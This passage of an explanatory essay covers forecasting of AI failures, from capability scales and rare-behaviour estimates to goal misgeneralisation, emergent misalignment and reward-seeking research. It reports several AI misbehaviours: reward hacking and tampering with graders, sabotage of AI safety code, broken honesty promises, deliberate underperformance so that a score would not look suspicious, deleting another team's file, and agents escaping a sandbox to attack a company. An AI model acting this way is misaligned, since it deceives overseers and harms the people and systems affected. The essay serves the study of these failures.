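Suppose a model has usually succeeded on questions rated up to 3 for quantitative reasoning and usually failed above that. A new chemistry question is rated 2 for scientific knowledge and 4 for quantitative reasoning. The assessor would forecast a failure, even if the model had never seen a chemistry question and had done well on other science tests. Someone who had only a single science score for the model would have forecast a success.

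*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports high predictive power both for new questions of familiar kinds and for whole tasks and benchmarks that the assessor was not trained on. The second result matters more for predicting failure, because ordinary benchmark scores are a weak guide to whether an individual answer will be correct, even within the same benchmark. This result suggests that many LLM failures follow from demands that people can describe.

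An assessor can't forecast failures that depend on something its scales don't measure. GPT-4 was far better at decoding a cipher with a shift of 3 than one with a shift of 2. Both tasks require the same reasoning, attention and knowledge, so an assessor using only the sixteen scales in *Scales++* would have given them the same forecast. A scale for how often a task occurs in training text could separate them, but somebody would first have to realise that frequency matters. The coffee mug question poses a similar problem, because it would probably get low ratings on most of the scales.

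The assessor needs the new question and a model's results on many rated questions. It could forecast failure on a type of task that nobody has tried, if the assessor already has scales for the demands that the task combines.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Some failures are too rare for developers to see before release. If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the usual upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million queries. If the true rate were one in 100,000, there would be a 99% chance that the tests found no failures, but users would see about ten per million queries.

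*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones and colleagues, describes a way to get more information from each test. The researchers use each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it would produce the unwanted behaviour, instead of recording only whether it did. This probability can be above zero even if the behaviour never appears in the test. For a specific output, anyone with access to the LLM's token probabilities can calculate it by multiplying the probabilities of the output's tokens.

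The forecast uses the highest of these probabilities, because a few unusual queries may cause most of the failures. Suppose the highest probability is one in a million among 100 queries, one in 100,000 among 1,000 queries, and one in 10,000 among 10,000 queries. It rises tenfold each time the number of queries does. If that continues, the highest probability among 10 million queries should be about one in ten. The developer could make this forecast from 10,000 queries, even though none of them was likely to produce the behaviour.

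Wu and Hilton had earlier forecast the probability of a single token in response to artificial prompts, and this method extends the idea to broader kinds of behaviour. But it depends on extrapolation, which is risky when the trend might change. If the highest probability in the example rose only fivefold at each step after 10,000 queries, the forecast for 10 million would be one in 80 instead of one in ten. Moore's extrapolation from his broadcast-news figures had the same problem.

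The test queries also have to resemble those users will send. Users may find new uses for a product after its release, and some will deliberately try to make it misbehave. However, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* cites evidence that the share of test cases in which attackers get past a model's safeguards grows predictably with the number of attempts.

Developers can use this method to estimate the probability of a failure that has never occurred, but only if they define the failure first. Anyone who had read the research on machine translation could have defined "fluent text unrelated to the audio" and measured how likely a recogniser was to produce it from silence. Developers could not have used the method to forecast the ring that beat KataGo, because they would have had to think of the ring first.

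## Can misgeneralised goals be foreseen in the same way?

In most of the failures described so far, a system attempts the intended task and gets it wrong. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent (a system that takes actions) remains competent on new data but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations, using simple video games. It argues that this kind of failure may be more dangerous than incompetence, because an incompetent agent mostly causes accidents, while a competent one can use all its abilities to bring about a bad result.

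Both kinds of failure can start when several rules fit the training data equally well, because training then gives no reason to prefer the right one. Norvig's handshake formula and the ten-entry table gave the same answer for every attendance up to nine. Similarly, if a coin is always at the right-hand end of a level, "go to the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. The two rules lead to different behaviour only when the coin is somewhere else.

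### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game for measuring how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. A program generates as many levels as the experimenters want. A character starts at the far left and has to reach a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin earns a reward. The designers varied the layout from level to level, but always put the coin at the end.

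Langosco and colleagues trained agents on video game levels where the coin was always at the end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

A success rate alone would have hidden this. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, an agent with the usual training got the coin in 59.1% of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. Someone who saw only the first figure might have thought the agent was a mediocre coin collector, when it was a good runner that often had the coin in its path.

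Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with randomly placed coins in some of the levels. Randomising the coin's position in 2% of levels greatly improved the results, and randomising it in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level, and the agents learned to collect coins wherever they were.

Langosco and colleagues also tried other games:

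| Training | New situation | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chests |

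In the cheese maze, the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and made the region larger for each new agent. The agents kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. The 2% figure from CoinRun therefore can't be used to predict how much variety another task needs.

To separate a wrong goal from incompetence, the researchers compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. One is that the agent is pursuing some reward R, and the other is that it is following a fixed routine d without any goal:

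p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) p(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) p(d)

The sums run over all the rewards and routines under consideration. If the agent earns little of the intended reward but p_agent is larger than p_device, it has misgeneralised its goal. In a small grid world, one agent reliably walked to where its target had been during training, and the method gave a probability of 99.99% that it was pursuing a goal. For an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed, the probability was 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger worlds, so nobody can apply it directly to an LLM.

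### Which rule will the agent learn?

Anyone who noticed that the coin never moved during training could have predicted where the agent might fail. People did predict failures of this kind, and public discussion of them goes back to at least 2016. Matthew Barnett suggested the game with keys and chests in 2019, and the maze with the cheese came from an idea that Evan Hubinger published in 2020. Later experiments confirmed that agents could fail in these ways, but researchers had designed the tests to show this, so the results do not measure how often such failures happen elsewhere.

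Predicting which rule an agent would learn was much harder. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn a rule that was easier than the intended one, either because it uses simpler features or because it gives more frequent feedback. For example, an agent finds keys more often than it opens chests. This expectation favours "go right" over "go to the coin", but it can't be used to choose between "go right" and "go to the wall at the end". The researchers had to test those two rules by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

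The agent's second component, the critic, estimated how much reward was still to come. Its estimates were highest when the character was just in front of the wall. So the two components had learned different rules from the same levels, and neither was the intended rule.

The yellow line is an even clearer case. Nothing in the training suggests whether colour or shape matters more, and a person could reasonably have guessed either. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for general principles by studying more than 100 ways of training agents on one or more tasks and testing them in over 250 new environments. They identify salient features as an important influence on agents' later behaviour. This may make better guesses possible, but a forecaster would need to know which features are salient to a network. The metamer experiments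 showed that a network's distinctions can be very different from a person's.

### Insecure code and broader misconduct

For an LLM, even listing the competing rules is difficult. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several LLMs on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code. This effect, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model. On a small set of questions the researchers had selected, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original almost never did.

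The control experiments help to explain this. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code when the request gave an educational reason for it. The original examples fit both the rule "write insecure code" and the rule "behave like somebody who is willing to harm users". The educational examples contain the same kind of code but do not support the second rule.

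This explanation is easy to give afterwards. Before publishing, Betley's team showed other researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, which suggests that experts would not have forecast the effect from the training data alone. Most retrospective claims about foresight lack a check like this.

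Later work offers some basis for prediction. In 2025 OpenAI researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with toxic characters in text. It was stronger in misaligned models and could distinguish them from other models, so a developer could look for it during training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes narrow training as eroding the model's earlier safety training. The idea of a learned character fits the controls better, because erosion alone doesn't explain why secure code was harmless, unless insecure code erodes safety training much more.

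In these experiments, people had deliberately chosen the bad examples. In November 2025, a team led by Monte MacDiarmid at Anthropic found that something similar could begin with reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring to get the reward without doing the task. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training that allowed such cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave elsewhere. When the researchers asked it to help with code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

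The team greatly reduced the wider misconduct by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but cheating no longer implied a willingness to disobey. Betley's control, which gave an educational reason, had worked in the same way, so researchers already had reason to expect that such an instruction might help. The 12% figure is a poor estimate for ordinary models because the team had taught this one about the exploits.

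### Does the model work for the grader?

During reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated process, scores an LLM's outputs. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. If the grader always rewards the intended behaviour, both tendencies produce the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. The study, by OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research, tries to distinguish the two tendencies by changing what a model believes about its grader.

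Simply putting the grader's preference in the prompt works badly, because a capable model may recognise the test. GPT-5.5 did so in one example and submitted code in the style that users were supposed to like. The researchers instead trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers a certain coding style, such as double quotation marks, while users prefer the alternative. A second copy learned the reverse. If R₁ and R₂ are the shares of programs in which the first and second copies use that style, the measure is

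gap = ln[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂ / (1 − R₂)]

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The comparison needs both parties because an earlier attempt, in which the researchers changed the model's beliefs about only one party at a time, gave a misleading result. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style it had read about in invented EU laws, reasoning that the leadership must support the law. When two parties were in conflict, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models had learned to please.

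The researchers then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, while the balance between the other parties changed comparatively little. Another test made the model choose between keeping a promise of honesty and finishing its task. The last column gives the ratio of the odds of a broken promise under the two beliefs.

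| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late version was already breaking these promises at close to the 87% rate before it had seen any of the documents. It largely stopped once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

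These results cover one training run and mostly coding tasks, and the released o3 had further training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the finding with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, but did not find the effect. That was one person's project during a course, and Olmo 3 probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3. Both results could be right, but it is too early to conclude that this kind of training automatically produces reward-seeking.

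Researchers foresaw this possibility. Ajeya Cotra described such models in 2022, and Joe Carlsmith did in 2023. As with recognisers that invent sentences, researchers could predict the form of the failure from the training objective several years before anyone measured it, though nobody could have calculated how often it would occur.

### Forecasts from the training process

Tests of a finished model come too late for a developer who wants to predict the next one's behaviour. Apollo Research announced in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that it was prioritising research on how misconduct arises over testing current models. The group's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

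Evolutionary biology has a similar tool, the Price equation, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning. In the simplest case, suppose training repeats each kind of attempt in proportion to its reward, w. Let s be 1 if an attempt has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. Then

change in average s = Cov(w, s) / average w

Suppose a model thinks about the grader in 20% of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 90% of the time, and the others 60% of the time. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66. The covariance between thinking about the grader and reward is 0.18 − 0.66 × 0.2 = 0.048, so the share of attempts in which the model thinks about the grader rises by 0.048/0.66, or about 7 percentage points, to 27%. Real training adjusts a network's weights more gradually, but the share still rises.

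Training can make a trait more common even if the trait doesn't cause success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* describes a simulation in which reward depended on a hidden quality of each action. A trait became more common when it was set to correlate positively with that quality, and less common when it was set to correlate negatively. A developer could therefore measure which traits accompany reward early in training and forecast which will spread. But they have to identify a trait before they can measure it, and the correlation may change as the model learns. A model also has to show a trait at least occasionally for reward to strengthen it, so *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* recommends paying more attention to what models try during training.

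Van der Weij and colleagues' most important forecast is that more varied training, for the same amount of computation, will favour the strategy of working out what the grader rewards. Suppose a developer runs a million training attempts, split evenly between kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets 100,000 attempts in which to develop if there are 10 kinds, but only 100 if there are 10,000. Working out what the grader rewards helps on every kind of task, so that strategy can develop over all million attempts in both cases.

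*Physics of RL*, an essay based on a toy model, reaches the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still win if training was varied enough. The boundary between winning and losing was roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. But arithmetic and careful reasoning also work in many environments, so variety should strengthen them too. The theory doesn't predict how much of the benefit would go to reward-seeking in a real LLM.

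### How much do current models cheat?

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using. These are some of the rates:

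| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in cheating rates mean little. For example, the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't explain a gap between 1% and 63%. Developers train all such models to predict text and then use reinforcement learning. Someone who knew only that general method could forecast that cheating was likely to occur somewhere, but could not rank the models. Even Google's models differ widely from one another. A better forecast would need details of each model's graders and safety training, which outsiders don't have.

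How often agents cheat depends on the setting as well as the model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, which could see their teammates' submissions. When there were no earlier submissions and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. A cheating rate measured on agents working alone may therefore be a poor guide to how the same agents behave in a team, much as speech recognisers' results on Switchboard were a poor guide to how they handled second speakers on a telephone.

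Cases of cheating are also harder to count than words. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an LLM to look for cheating in the records of its own tests. The institute treats the counts as lower bounds because the LLM may miss some cases.

### Is speech recognition a good guide to goals?

There is a strong argument that misgeneralised goals can be foreseen in the same way. For both Whisper's invented captions and the agent that ran past the coin, a tester could have identified the right test from the objective and the gaps in the data. The remedies are also similar. Zolkepli taught Whisper to tell silence from spoken stock phrases by training it on both, which is equivalent to moving the coin in some of the agent's training levels.

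The two kinds of failure are also less distinct than they look. When Whisper invented a recipe, it transcribed incompetently, but one could also say it competently continued a cookery video. Langosco and colleagues themselves say that ability and goal are hard to separate in systems that only label or predict. Speech engineers also knew about flawed scores long before reward hacking in LLMs. For example, Keung and colleagues' adjustment for length lowered the error rate on audiobooks but caused most of the loops on other speech.

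The first argument against is that speech recognition has an answer key and reward-seeking does not. Anyone who doubts a transcript can listen to the recording, and a linguist could correct even the faulty references for Switchboard. But a model that aims to satisfy the grader and one that aims to serve its developers may produce exactly the same answer, so checking the output cannot tell them apart. One has to find out what the model would have done if it had different beliefs.

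Unlike recognisers, LLMs also sometimes behave differently because they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The forecasting methods that worked for recognisers all assume that a system treats the test sample like any other data. If a model can distinguish the two, a larger or more realistic sample may not help much.

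A speech recogniser also does not act on its errors. A wrong transcript can do serious harm in a hospital, but only if somebody relies on it. Agents, by contrast, can take harmful actions themselves. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

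The most serious difference is that training on varied data, which did most to improve speech recognisers, may fail to remove reward-seeking and could strengthen it. Varied data made Whisper much more robust than recognisers trained on audiobooks. It also worked in CoinRun, because an agent that always goes right loses the reward whenever the coin is somewhere else. But reward-seeking doesn't lose reward on any new task that is graded correctly, and it gets more reward than honest work when the grader is mistaken.

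The analogy is a sound guide to where to look for failures, but a much weaker reason to trust a good result. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% may mean that OpenAI has trained most of the cheating out of it, as Baidu trained out many errors on Indian accents, but a model that recognised the scenarios as tests could get the same score. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which stops developers from training on them but doesn't stop a model from guessing that it is being graded. Looking inside the network may help detect this. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled from Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.
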